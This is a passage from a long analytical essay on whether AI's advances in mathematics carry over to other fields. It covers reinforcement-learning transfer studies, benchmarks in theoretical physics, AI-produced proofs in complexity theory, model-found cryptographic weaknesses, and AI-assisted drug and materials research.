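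Scores on science and programming give a steadier comparison. The table adds an experiment from *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) on the smaller Qwen3-4B. All four models were trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics only, and the figures are changes in score, in percentage points.

| Model and year of experiment | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Programming |
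|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 2025 | +27.4 | +15.1 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, 2026 | +11.9 | +4.9 | +5.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 2026 | +2.0 | −2.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, 2026 | +8.2 | 0.0 | +24.4 |

The last row uses an easier programming test than the others. Programming scores rose in every case, though Gemma's barely did, and science scores rose in two of the four. Gemma's mathematics improved little with the training, perhaps because its makers had already tuned it to follow instructions and solve problems, so there was little improvement to carry over to other subjects. The Qwen models were "base" models, trained only to predict text, so almost any further training might have produced some of their improvement.

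Yin and colleagues' main experiment supports that suspicion. They trained another copy of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 ordinary chat requests that had no right answers, and rewarded the responses that a second model predicted people would prefer. This raised the model's score on MATH500 from 71.6 to 79.2, almost as much as training on mathematics, which raised it to 79.8. The two trained copies also scored nearly the same on programming. On one benchmark of open-ended conversation, the chat-trained copy won 61 per cent of comparisons, the mathematics-trained copy 30 per cent and the untrained model 4 per cent. Training on mathematics was better preparation for the hardest competition problems, but it did not improve other skills more than training on chat did.

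*When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar imbalance. Training a small model on science, logic or puzzles also raised its score in mathematics. Science improved somewhat after training in other subjects, while logic and puzzles improved mainly after training on logic and puzzles. If larger models behave similarly, mathematics would be one of the first subjects to improve, whatever a company trains its model on. That would make it a sensitive indicator but prone to false alarms, since it would improve even when skills that are harder to improve did not.

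Cheng and colleagues suggest that transfer is so erratic because training on mathematics mostly changes how often a model uses the strategies it already has. They collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after the mathematics training, and sorted them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, and about 87 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy found among the untrained model's 16. In one programming question, however, all 16 original answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the later ones used a faster search.

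They turn this into a formula. Let S be the strategies that the training favours for a new problem, and M the strategies that work on it. In their simplified model, the chance that the trained model picks a strategy that works is

P(S and M) / P(S)

where both probabilities are those of the untrained model. Suppose the untrained model would choose strategy A half the time, B 30 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent, and only B works. It picks the right one 30 per cent of the time. If mathematics favours B and C, that rises to 30/50, or 60 per cent. If mathematics favours A and C, it falls to zero. On this account mathematics helps with work that calls for a mathematician's habits and gets in the way of work that calls for different ones. A programmer who searches systematically gains, and a negotiator might not.

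*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models that practised mathematics while looking things up for themselves got better at finding information on other subjects. Models that practised with reference material already chosen for them did worse than the untrained model on a search benchmark. Both groups trained on mathematical problems, and the way they had worked on those problems carried over to other tasks.

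All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used far smaller ones. The leading companies' models are probably much larger, and gains in mathematics might transfer more readily to other subjects in a larger model. The experiments still show that these gains can fail to transfer, and that the outcome depends on the model, the method and the task.

### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

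The best models are also uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows some coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

On a single try, the top five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, and the average for the same five fell to 85.8 per cent. Some fall is inevitable when all 16 answers must be right. If errors were scattered at random, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would get all 16 right only 61 per cent of the time. The estimated average is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions.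 Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or miscounted objects. Longer reasoning hardly helped with these. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its consistent success on mathematical and symbolic questions from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent, but on visual questions only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent. Success in mathematics is therefore a weaker guide to work that depends on looking, such as surgery or archaeology, than to work done in text.

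Human and model accuracy were also negatively correlated across 19 types of question (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. As with the Olympiad medal, an achievement that is evidence of other abilities in a person may not be evidence of them in a model. Anyone who can do research mathematics can count the objects in a picture, but a model that can do research mathematics might not be able to.

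The exam does not show that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several models had failed it, so the results show where models fail but greatly exaggerate how often. The researchers also dropped families of questions when too many people got the original question wrong. Even so, individual people answered only 90.8 per cent of the remaining originals correctly, fewer than the best models did, and the researchers did not test whether a person could get 16 in a row right.

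The difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time matters more when comparing mathematics with other professions. A mathematician with a proof checker can run a model a thousand times and keep the one attempt that works. OpenAI's October release was a success even though its model had made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems it tried. A patient or client usually gets one answer, and no program can pick out the good answer from many attempts. Mathematical results are evidence of the best a model can do, so they don't show how bad its worst answers are, which matters in many professions.

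In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. Such errors would worry a lawyer in particular, because much of a professional's value lies in noticing that a case which looks routine differs from the textbook in one respect.

### What benchmarks leave out of expert work

Kearns asks whether benchmarks measure the things they are named after, a question psychologists also ask about their questionnaires. A model's score on a mathematics benchmark is useful only so far as it predicts how well the model can do work people need, such as pricing insurance or teaching a child algebra.

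Benchmarks can differ widely from expert work. GPQA presents a finished question and a choice of answers. A working chemist has to decide which question is worth a year of work, notice that an instrument is drifting, judge whether a rival's result is sound, persuade a sceptical colleague or funder, and answer for her mistakes. Tests of long tasks on a computer come closer to this work, and on Epoch's second component they loaded in the opposite direction from advanced mathematics. A high correlation between benchmarks shows that models good at one kind of test tend to be good at another, but it is much weaker evidence that they will be good at the parts of a job that no test covers.

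It is hard to tell from the leading models whether training in mathematics improves their other skills, because companies train them on everything at once, including textbooks, programs, conversations, scientific papers and whatever specialised exercises the company could buy or build. If a model gets better at mathematics and at drafting contracts in the same year, the mathematics training may have helped with the contracts, the company may have trained it on contracts separately, or it may have improved at both because it was made larger. A clean test would train a leading model twice, once with mathematics and once with the same amount of something else, and compare the two on work that neither had practised. Even that would be hard to interpret, as Epoch's essay points out, because outsiders don't know what the companies' models were trained on and so can't tell which tasks are new to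 them.

Premise 3 therefore holds best as a correlation. A company whose model leads in mathematics probably also has one of the better models for economics or law, and the next model that is better at mathematics will probably be better in those fields too. The small experiments give little reason to think that the gains in mathematics cause the gains elsewhere. If they don't, progress in other professions depends on companies continuing to pay for training in each of them, and an economist could learn more about the near future from how much companies spend on training models in economics than from the next famous theorem a model proves.

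## Theoretical physics, theoretical computer science and cryptography

Premise 4 holds that nothing will stop AI from doing in other fields what it has done in mathematics. The easiest test of this premise is in three neighbouring fields whose work is largely mathematical. Theoretical physicists work out the consequences of theories about nature, theoretical computer scientists prove how much work a computer must do to solve a problem, and cryptographers design ways to protect data and look for ways to break them. If AI had stalled even in fields this close to mathematics, lawyers and historians could have ignored the warning.

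### Fifty unpublished calculations

In May 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem he had solved but never published, so the model couldn't have memorised the answer. The model failed but did better than he expected, according to Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind then asked other physicists for more problems of this kind.

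*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents the resulting set of 50 problems, which range from fluid flow to cosmology. Each had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check but hard to guess or look up. Some contributors used a result from their notes that they had never bothered to publish. More often, contributors changed a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the published answer no longer applied.

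One problem is to calculate when information starts to escape from a kind of black hole in four dimensions. A published paper does this in five dimensions, and the solver has to find it, adapt its equations, and write a program that handles the points where they break down. Raju, who co-wrote the paper, needed about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that only a few other experts could have solved the problem without AI, and that they would have needed several days.

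The researchers tested five agents, each a language model that could run programs, once with web search and once without. No agent received hints.

| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without it | Cost of the run with web search, at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 | $95 |
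| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 |

Astra's run cost about $2.30 a problem. An agent with 90 per cent accuracy would get at least 49 out of 50 right only about 3 per cent of the time. Astra's accuracy is therefore probably above 90 per cent, but its lead over Claude could easily be luck. Weaker agents sometimes made mistakes that an expert would have spotted. On the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

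At first Astra appeared to have solved nearly 90 per cent of the problems. To find out what had gone wrong with the others, the researchers gave it the experts' solutions, and its replies pointed to subtle errors in several of them. The experts checked and corrected their work, and their new answers matched Astra's. That left one problem Astra had failed, which no other agent solved either. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and it depended partly on a play on words in the question.

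This check could catch an expert's error only where Astra gave a different answer. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked to the companies. Neither point is likely to change the score much, since the answers are exact numbers that two solvers would rarely get wrong in the same way.

AI's performance on such problems improved quickly. In May the best score on CritPt, an earlier set of 70 research-level physics problems, was 30.6 per cent, according to Hugging Face's *physics-intern*. Chandra and colleagues think their problems are harder on average, though they suspect that some older physics benchmarks contain marking errors. In Raju's preliminary results in September, leading models scored about 60 per cent. Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version, because people had already contributed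 the hardest problems they could.

But the problems cover only one stage of research. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, and had advised contributors to publish anything important instead of submitting it. Before doing such a calculation, a physicist has to build a theory, decide what to ask about it, and turn that question into something a person can compute. In the researchers' experience, agents are worse at these earlier steps. When asked for new problems, they dwell on details that people find uninteresting. When a problem is too hard, they are also poor at switching to an easier one still worth solving. The researchers say that they have not measured any of this and that others may have had different experiences.

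### How physicists work now

Some of the most eminent theorists already use AI. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theoretical physicist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, and Juan Maldacena acknowledged OpenAI's models in two papers in 2026. Maldacena uses them to search the literature and do calculations, and says more and more physicists find AI helpful with calculations that used to be too long. Another physicist reported that Claude had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours. That work had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand.

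Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin keeps agents running day and night. He contributed one of the wrong answers to TheoPhysEval, and now has Astra check one of his old papers every day. It nearly always finds something to comment on. During an October interview, Matthew Schwartz of Harvard counted 20 open sessions on his computer, each with 10 to 20 agents at work, according to 果壳's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese retelling of Kagan-Kans's article. He had earlier described in Anthropic's *vibe physics* how he supervised Claude through a single calculation at the level of a second-year graduate student.

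OpenAI gives Karch a free subscription, and Anthropic has given Schwartz extra usage, so neither is disinterested. Matt von Hippel, a former particle theorist who writes the blog 4gravitons, provides a more public test. Physicists predict how particles scatter by adding up corrections, and each extra "loop" adds a finer correction that is much harder to calculate. In June 2026, Anastasia Volovich told a conference that physicists should judge any AI takeover by whether AI could do a certain nine-loop calculation. Von Hippel repeated the challenge on his blog, and by late September Anthropic had met it with a model that wasn't reserved for internal use.

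The calculation cost about $1,000 and followed a method that physicists had already worked out. Another group obtained most of the result at around the same time with much less help from AI. Von Hippel, whom Anthropic paid to write about the result, thinks we can learn little from it about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs, but a lot about what a theorist with $1,000 to spare can now do.

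AI also lets physicists work outside their specialities. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist, used Astra for a paper on lattice gauge theory, in which physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid. Peter Woit of Columbia University writes in *AI and Chiral Fermions* that, as far as he knows, Craig had never published on the subject before. Astra did the work of a mathematician, supplying long stretches of rigorous proof.

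From January to October 2026, physicists posted about 30 per cent more papers in arXiv's high-energy theory category than in the same months of 2025. The largest annual rise in the previous 20 years was 8 per cent. Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are poorly written but that the science in them is probably solid. Nobody has time to read them all to check. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared the situation to an endless buffet, where even excellent food is no use to people who are already full.

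Physicists have become more secretive, as mathematicians have. Janna Levin, an astrophysicist at Barnard College, is hurrying to finish a project before AI can do it. She told Kenneth Chang of The New York Times very little about it, in case someone typed the idea into a model and published first. Estadão published the article in Portuguese as *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo*. Others avoid the technology. Sarah Demers chairs Yale's physics department and is leading the American Physical Society's work on an AI policy statement, yet she has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026).

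### Theories that only experiments can decide between

Despite this activity, nobody has yet credited AI with a major discovery in physics. Marcela Carena, who heads the Perimeter Institute in Canada, told Chang that choosing between consistent theories requires testing them against nature, as the pseudonymous scientist in Defector also argued. Her remark appears in the Russian version of Chang's article, *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026), whose headline goes much further and calls AI powerless. Daniel Harlow of MIT similarly pointed out that no machine can certify that a theory of quantum gravity is the right one.

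Carena is right about physics, but her argument protects theoretical physicists less than it seems to, because most of them don't run experiments. Those who study quantum gravity have worked without direct tests for decades. To observe gravity's quantum effects directly, they would need a particle collider about a million billion times more powerful than the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful ever built. In November a Stanford physicist posted a new proposal for quantum gravity that he had developed with Astra over several months. Experimenters can't test it, as is also true of the quantum gravity theories people devised without AI.

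Slow experiments delay finding out which theories are correct, whether people or AI proposed them. They may even make theorists less valuable, since AI can produce ideas far faster than experimenters can test them. Theorists are safer if physicists still need a person to decide which questions are worth asking and which theories are worth the cost of testing.

At a panel discussion reported by Physics World, four experts broadly agreed that this kind of taste or creativity is what people contribute to physics. But two of the speakers, Schwartz and Ginsberg, each predicted there that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade. In his interview with Kagan-Kans, Schwartz expected AI to manage most of the creative steps, and to write papers from beginning to end, by the summer of 2027. Raju said only that people would keep doing the thinking for at least a few months.

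### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

One of AI's greatest achievements in physics so far is a piece of mathematics. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a kind of theory that physicists later used to describe every fundamental force except gravity. The "pure" version for the strong nuclear force contains only gluons, which carry the force, and leaves out the quarks they hold together. Physicists calculate with such theories using approximations and computer simulations, which agree very well with experiment. But nobody had proved that the exact quantum theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions.

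On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, in a 1,147-page proof. The company had approached David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on Yang–Mills theory, and he assembled a committee of five to examine it. Lean could check every step, but people still had to judge whether the object in the proof was what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory. In November the committee accepted the proof in a report titled *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. The committee also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the result.

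The proof covers half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. This half was still unproven in late November, although simulations leave physicists in little doubt that the gap exists.

Many physicists were unimpressed. Karch posted that the result tidied up a matter for fastidious mathematicians and that no physicist cared. He has a point, since the proof changed no prediction and settled no experimental question. Von Hippel, writing before the committee had reported, thought this attitude might be out of date. Physicists had learned not to wait for rigorous proofs because mathematicians took so long to produce them, and AI has made producing them much faster.

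He also points out that once somebody has expressed part of physics in Lean, companies can train models on it as they do on mathematics. Many disputes about quantum gravity are mathematical, such as whether the various string theories are all versions of a single theory. A proof could settle some of them, though it couldn't establish that string theory is true. If von Hippel is right, programs will become able to check more of physics, and this may include the work of theorists who now feel safe because programs can't check it.

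### Two limits on computation

AI reached theoretical computer science and mathematics at the same time. OpenAI's August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included results on arithmetic circuits and quantum complexity as well as group theory and combinatorics. OpenAI says nobody had made progress on the main question in any of the ten for at least a decade. More important results followed in November, within days of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

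The first was VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. Its best-known example compares two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For the grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row,

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For an n-by-n grid, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of n! products, which for n = 20 is more than two billion billion. The minus signs in the determinant let a computer combine rows of the grid so that most of the terms cancel, and finish in roughly n³ steps, or about 8,000 for n = 20. The permanent has no minus signs, and the number of steps in the best method anyone had found for it roughly doubles each time n rises by one.

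A formula is in the class VP if the number of additions and multiplications a computer needs to evaluate it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. On 23 November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that the two classes differ, so no shortcut like the determinant's exists for the permanent. Both companies also provided Lean versions. The result is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in computer science, but does not prove it, because P ≠ NP concerns computers that can do anything with their data, not just add and multiply.

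Aaronson, who works on complexity theory, reported the proofs in a post titled *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. With only five weeks of the year left, Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called VP ≠ VNP "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

The second result came a day later and concerns multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or grids of numbers. The school method takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen discovered a faster one, and over the following decades researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It can't go below 2, because the answer has n² entries and the computer has to write each one. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

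The exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, not 2 as many researchers had expected. In October, OpenAI published a method with this exponent, which outside researchers have since confirmed with their own proofs. In November, it released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, by Andreas Maier, describes both results. Doubling the number of rows and columns in two very large matrices multiplies the work by 8 with the method taught in school, by about 5.2 with the previous record and by about 4.8 with the new one. Computers won't necessarily become faster as a result, because the exponent describes only how the work grows, and some earlier record-breaking methods had so much fixed overhead that nobody used them.

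Both November results are lower bounds, which are among the hardest theorems to prove in this field. A researcher needs only one good idea to find a faster method, but proving that none exists means ruling out every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of. These results are hard to reconcile with the August view that AI mainly finds counterexamples and makes lucky use of known techniques.

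### Cryptography, where other people have to respond

Most cryptography depends on mathematical problems that seem too hard to solve in a reasonable time. Designers can rarely prove that these problems are hard, so they publish a scheme, and people start to trust it if it survives years of attacks by other experts. AI is well suited to attacking these schemes, since a successful attack is often easy to check.

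In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures meant to resist future quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and its finding effectively halved the scheme's key strength, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, each of which doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts that work by far more than half. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had yet deployed it, so the discovery did no harm and probably prevented future harm.

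AI has also strengthened cryptography. One of OpenAI's August results concerned the closest vector problem, which is to find the point in a lattice (a regular many-dimensional grid) nearest to a given location. The model proved that the problem is hard in a stronger sense than anyone had shown before. This has implications for quantum-resistant cryptography, much of which relies on lattices (The Quantum Insider, *OpenAI Says Next-Generation Model Solved 10 Major Open Problems in Quantum Complexity*, 2026).

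On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers on lattices. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and one describes a new attack. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break the current US standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve. The US standards agency, NIST, said three days later that it remained confident in those standards.

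On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer quantum-resistant standards. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

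By then the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move to the first half of 2027. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

When AI settles a conjecture in topology, mostly topologists have to adjust. The cryptography findings affected government agencies, companies and investors within days, though most of the people affected will never read the mathematics. Cryptographers suddenly had more work, because someone has to judge each new attack, choose replacements for weak schemes and help organisations install them.

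### How soon the neighbouring fields followed

AI reached all three fields within months of May's unit distance result, the first to alarm mathematicians. AI broke the HAWK signature scheme about two months later, and OpenAI's August release included theoretical computer science as a matter of course. In physics, models mastered expert calculations in September and October. According to 果壳, Aaronson knows physicists who put their field 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. By that estimate, counting from May, AI's first major discovery in physics would come between November 2026 and May 2027. If it hasn't come by the end of 2027, Carena's argument will look considerably stronger.

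Not all of these successes are separate evidence that AI can spread beyond mathematics. VP ≠ VNP is a theorem with a Lean proof, so a model that can settle famous conjectures in number theory would probably prove it too, whether or not AI is going to take over law. In the invented example used earlier, AI's takeover of mathematics raised the probability that it would take over another field from 30 to 39 per cent. Suppose that, once AI has taken over mathematics, it also takes over theoretical computer science in 99 per cent of the cases where it will take over the other field and in 97 per cent of those where it won't. Learning that it has taken over theoretical computer science then raises the 39 per cent by less than one percentage point.

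Physics could provide better evidence, because some of its work has no automatic check. If AI took over all of theoretical physics in 90 per cent of the first group of cases and 60 per cent of the second, seeing that happen would raise the 39 per cent to 49. But so far AI has taken over only the calculations, which TheoPhysEval could mark by program. AI's success at them fits the view that it advances wherever answers are easy to check, which is also Aaronson's explanation for why mathematics and programming came first. Cryptographic attacks fit this view too. Premise 4 has therefore held where it was most likely to hold, but these three fields don't yet give a historian any evidence of whether it will hold for work whose answers are harder to check.

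There is much less evidence of lost jobs than of changed work. In February 2026, von Hippel argued in 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* that universities and funders, not the technology, determine when AI replaces theorists. They decide how many theorists to employ, and they could cut posts before AI can do the whole job or keep them long afterwards. In cryptography, the need to replace weak systems should increase demand for experts, at least for a few years.

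The first effects on employment are more likely to appear among beginners. Chandra and colleagues write that some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for young researchers, who could learn a technique while producing an original, publishable result. They now consider such problems suitable only as practice. Karch believes physicists come to understand concepts by doing enough routine calculations, and he doesn't see how students could skip that step.

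Michael Brenner, who works at Harvard and Google, told Chang that he wished he were starting graduate school now. Raju, however, has stopped taking doctoral students until he has a better idea of what awaits them. Some students already earn $80 to $100 an hour writing problems for companies that sell training data to AI developers. Karch thinks that is good money for a side job, but points out that it isn't a career and doesn't come with health insurance.

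## Sciences that depend on experiments

Biologists, chemists, doctors and experimental physicists have to check their answers by experiment, which makes their fields a harder test of premise 4 than theoretical physics or computer science. In biomedicine, unlike mathematics, each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative", as Zitnik writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), so a model has few results to learn from and gets them late.

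The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published, he asked Google DeepMind's AI agent Co-Scientist the same question. Within two days it produced five possible explanations. The one it ranked first matched his team's, that some superbugs pick up tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had accessed his computer, and Google confirmed that it had not, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026).

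Penadés could recognise the right explanation at once because his team had already done the experiments. Without those results, he could have chosen between the five plausible ideas only by testing them in the laboratory. Still, a good guess about which to test first could have saved his team years.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 for reading, analysis and writing and 60 for experiments. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the 40 days shrink to 4 and the project takes 64. That is only about 1.6 times faster overall. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

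1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI makes 90 per cent of the work ten times faster, the whole becomes 1/0.19, or about 5.3, times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole could become no more than 1/(1 − f) times faster, because the experiments would take as long as before.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share ten times faster | That share instant | Ten times faster, and half as much experimental work |
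|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 7.1 |

AI might also choose experiments so well that a laboratory needs fewer of them, a possibility the formula leaves out but the last column includes. In the 100-day project, halving the experimental work saves another 30 days, whereas doing the analysis instantly would save only another four.

The formula also ignores how often projects succeed. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, has said AI could cut the time to develop a drug from twelve years to seven or eight, and better safety predictions could double the success rate from 8 to 16 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. The shorter schedule alone would make development at most 1.7 times faster. With both changes, a company running the same number of programmes at once would get about three times as many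 drugs approved per year, if failed programmes were shortened in the same proportion. These figures are an executive's hopes, and it will take years to find out whether they were realistic.

On the other side, people have to check what AI produces, and the formula doesn't count that time either.

### What 637 scientists reported

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on how AI has changed scientists' work. It combines a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of about 2,700 specialised AI models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, all sorted by scientific task. Scientists made up a larger share of Gemini use than of employment, and nearly half of those surveyed used some form of AI every day. They mostly used language models for analysis, programming and writing, and specialised models for predictions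 within their own field.

On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. The bottleneck formula gives about the same saving for a 40-hour week if a fifth of the work becomes ten times faster. A scientist would then finish the same work about 1.2 times as fast.

*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Mihai Codreanu, reports that 44 per cent of respondents had seen their main bottleneck move to a later stage of research over the previous two years. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Nearly a quarter said they were constrained by physical experiments or data collection, and in the physical sciences and engineering the figure was closer to a third.

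Among scientists who saved time by using AI, 88 per cent spent more than a tenth of the saved time verifying its output, and nearly half spent more than a quarter. The share was highest in health and the life sciences, where checking can mean going back to the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble that he doesn't expect the need for checking to disappear as models improve, since clinical testing and replication are part of how science works.

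Google, which sells the technology, carried out the study with Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, and people may not know how long a task would have taken without help. The growing backlog of untested hypotheses is a somewhat more believable finding because it is awkward for a company that sells AI. But Codreanu and colleagues did not measure how good the hypotheses were. About half the scientists said AI had pushed their own work towards safer projects, so some of the backlog may be ideas that could be ignored with little loss.

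### Designing molecules and testing them

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target and can serve as the starting point for a drug. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, and Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* rates this as equal to or better than the work of leading human experts. A general-purpose model can evidently do expert design work in a field that has no equivalent of Lean, where only an experiment can show whether a design works.

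Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reported further results in October, from the company's work with six organisations that develop medicines. According to 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month, almost without supervision, for Divergence Labs, which is working on food allergies. The designs were meant to strip IgE, the antibody behind allergic reactions, off the immune cells it attaches to. Early screening found 20 that did so, and three of them beat the standard drug.

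BigHat Biosciences tested far fewer molecules, about 1,010 variants in ten weeks, in a partly automated laboratory. Midway through, Claude and the researchers went back to the raw data and changed both the measurements and the plan. The best variant bound its target more than ten times as tightly as the original. The simple formula does not account for this kind of gain, because AI improved the later experiments as well as the analysis between them.

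AI had an even larger effect on paperwork. Manufacturing chemists at a third company, Enveda, had been spending up to 75 per cent of their time on documents. In a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed. It also cut the time people spent on the review by 89 per cent. If all paperwork became that much faster, the formula implies that a chemist who had spent 75 per cent of their time on it could do about three times as much work.

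None of this has reached patients. Anthropic also bought Mithril Medicine, which its founder, Cody Tranbarger, ran alone. In less than 18 months, he took a treatment for a rare childhood muscle disease from an idea to encouraging first results in mice. He used Claude to manage contracts, logistics and experiments at 11 outside laboratories. Claude did much of the administration he might otherwise have hired staff to do, while people at the laboratories did the experiments. Even if all goes well, human trials can't begin before the end of 2028.

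AI can do little to shorten those trials. Dataconomy reported that Anthropic's own head of life sciences, Kauderer-Abrams, has said it can't shorten them. Doctors have to wait to find out whether a drug helps people live five years longer. AI can save time beforehand by helping to plan the trial, which Bristol Myers Squibb now uses Claude to do. It could save much more by picking drugs that are less likely to fail.

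Some early evidence suggests that AI can choose promising drugs to test. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He chose two from the literature and his own experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. The result is striking, but the sample is very small. If the two effective drugs had been randomly distributed among the five, both would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30 per cent of the time.

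### Robotic laboratories

Robots could remove part of the bottleneck by doing the experiments. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and scan the results with X-rays, and an AI agent uses each result to propose the next experiment. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the laboratory runs these cycles about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People set the laboratory's direction and decide what to test next. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and logs in from bed to try to fix it.

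Faster lab work makes the human part of the research the bottleneck again. If making and measuring samples took nine-tenths of the time, doing it 100 times faster would make the whole project about nine times faster, and the remaining human work would then take more than 90 per cent of the time. People can also get the human part wrong. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction.

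More recent systems do some of the checking themselves. In October 2026 the Chinese news site 科学网 described a Google system that designs molecules, tests them with a liquid-handling robot and revises its designs. It keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips, so it can detect likely collisions or empty containers before the robot moves. In one search it seemed to have found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule didn't recognise the target at all. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google calls it a research prototype, and scientists still review the designs and watch the robot.

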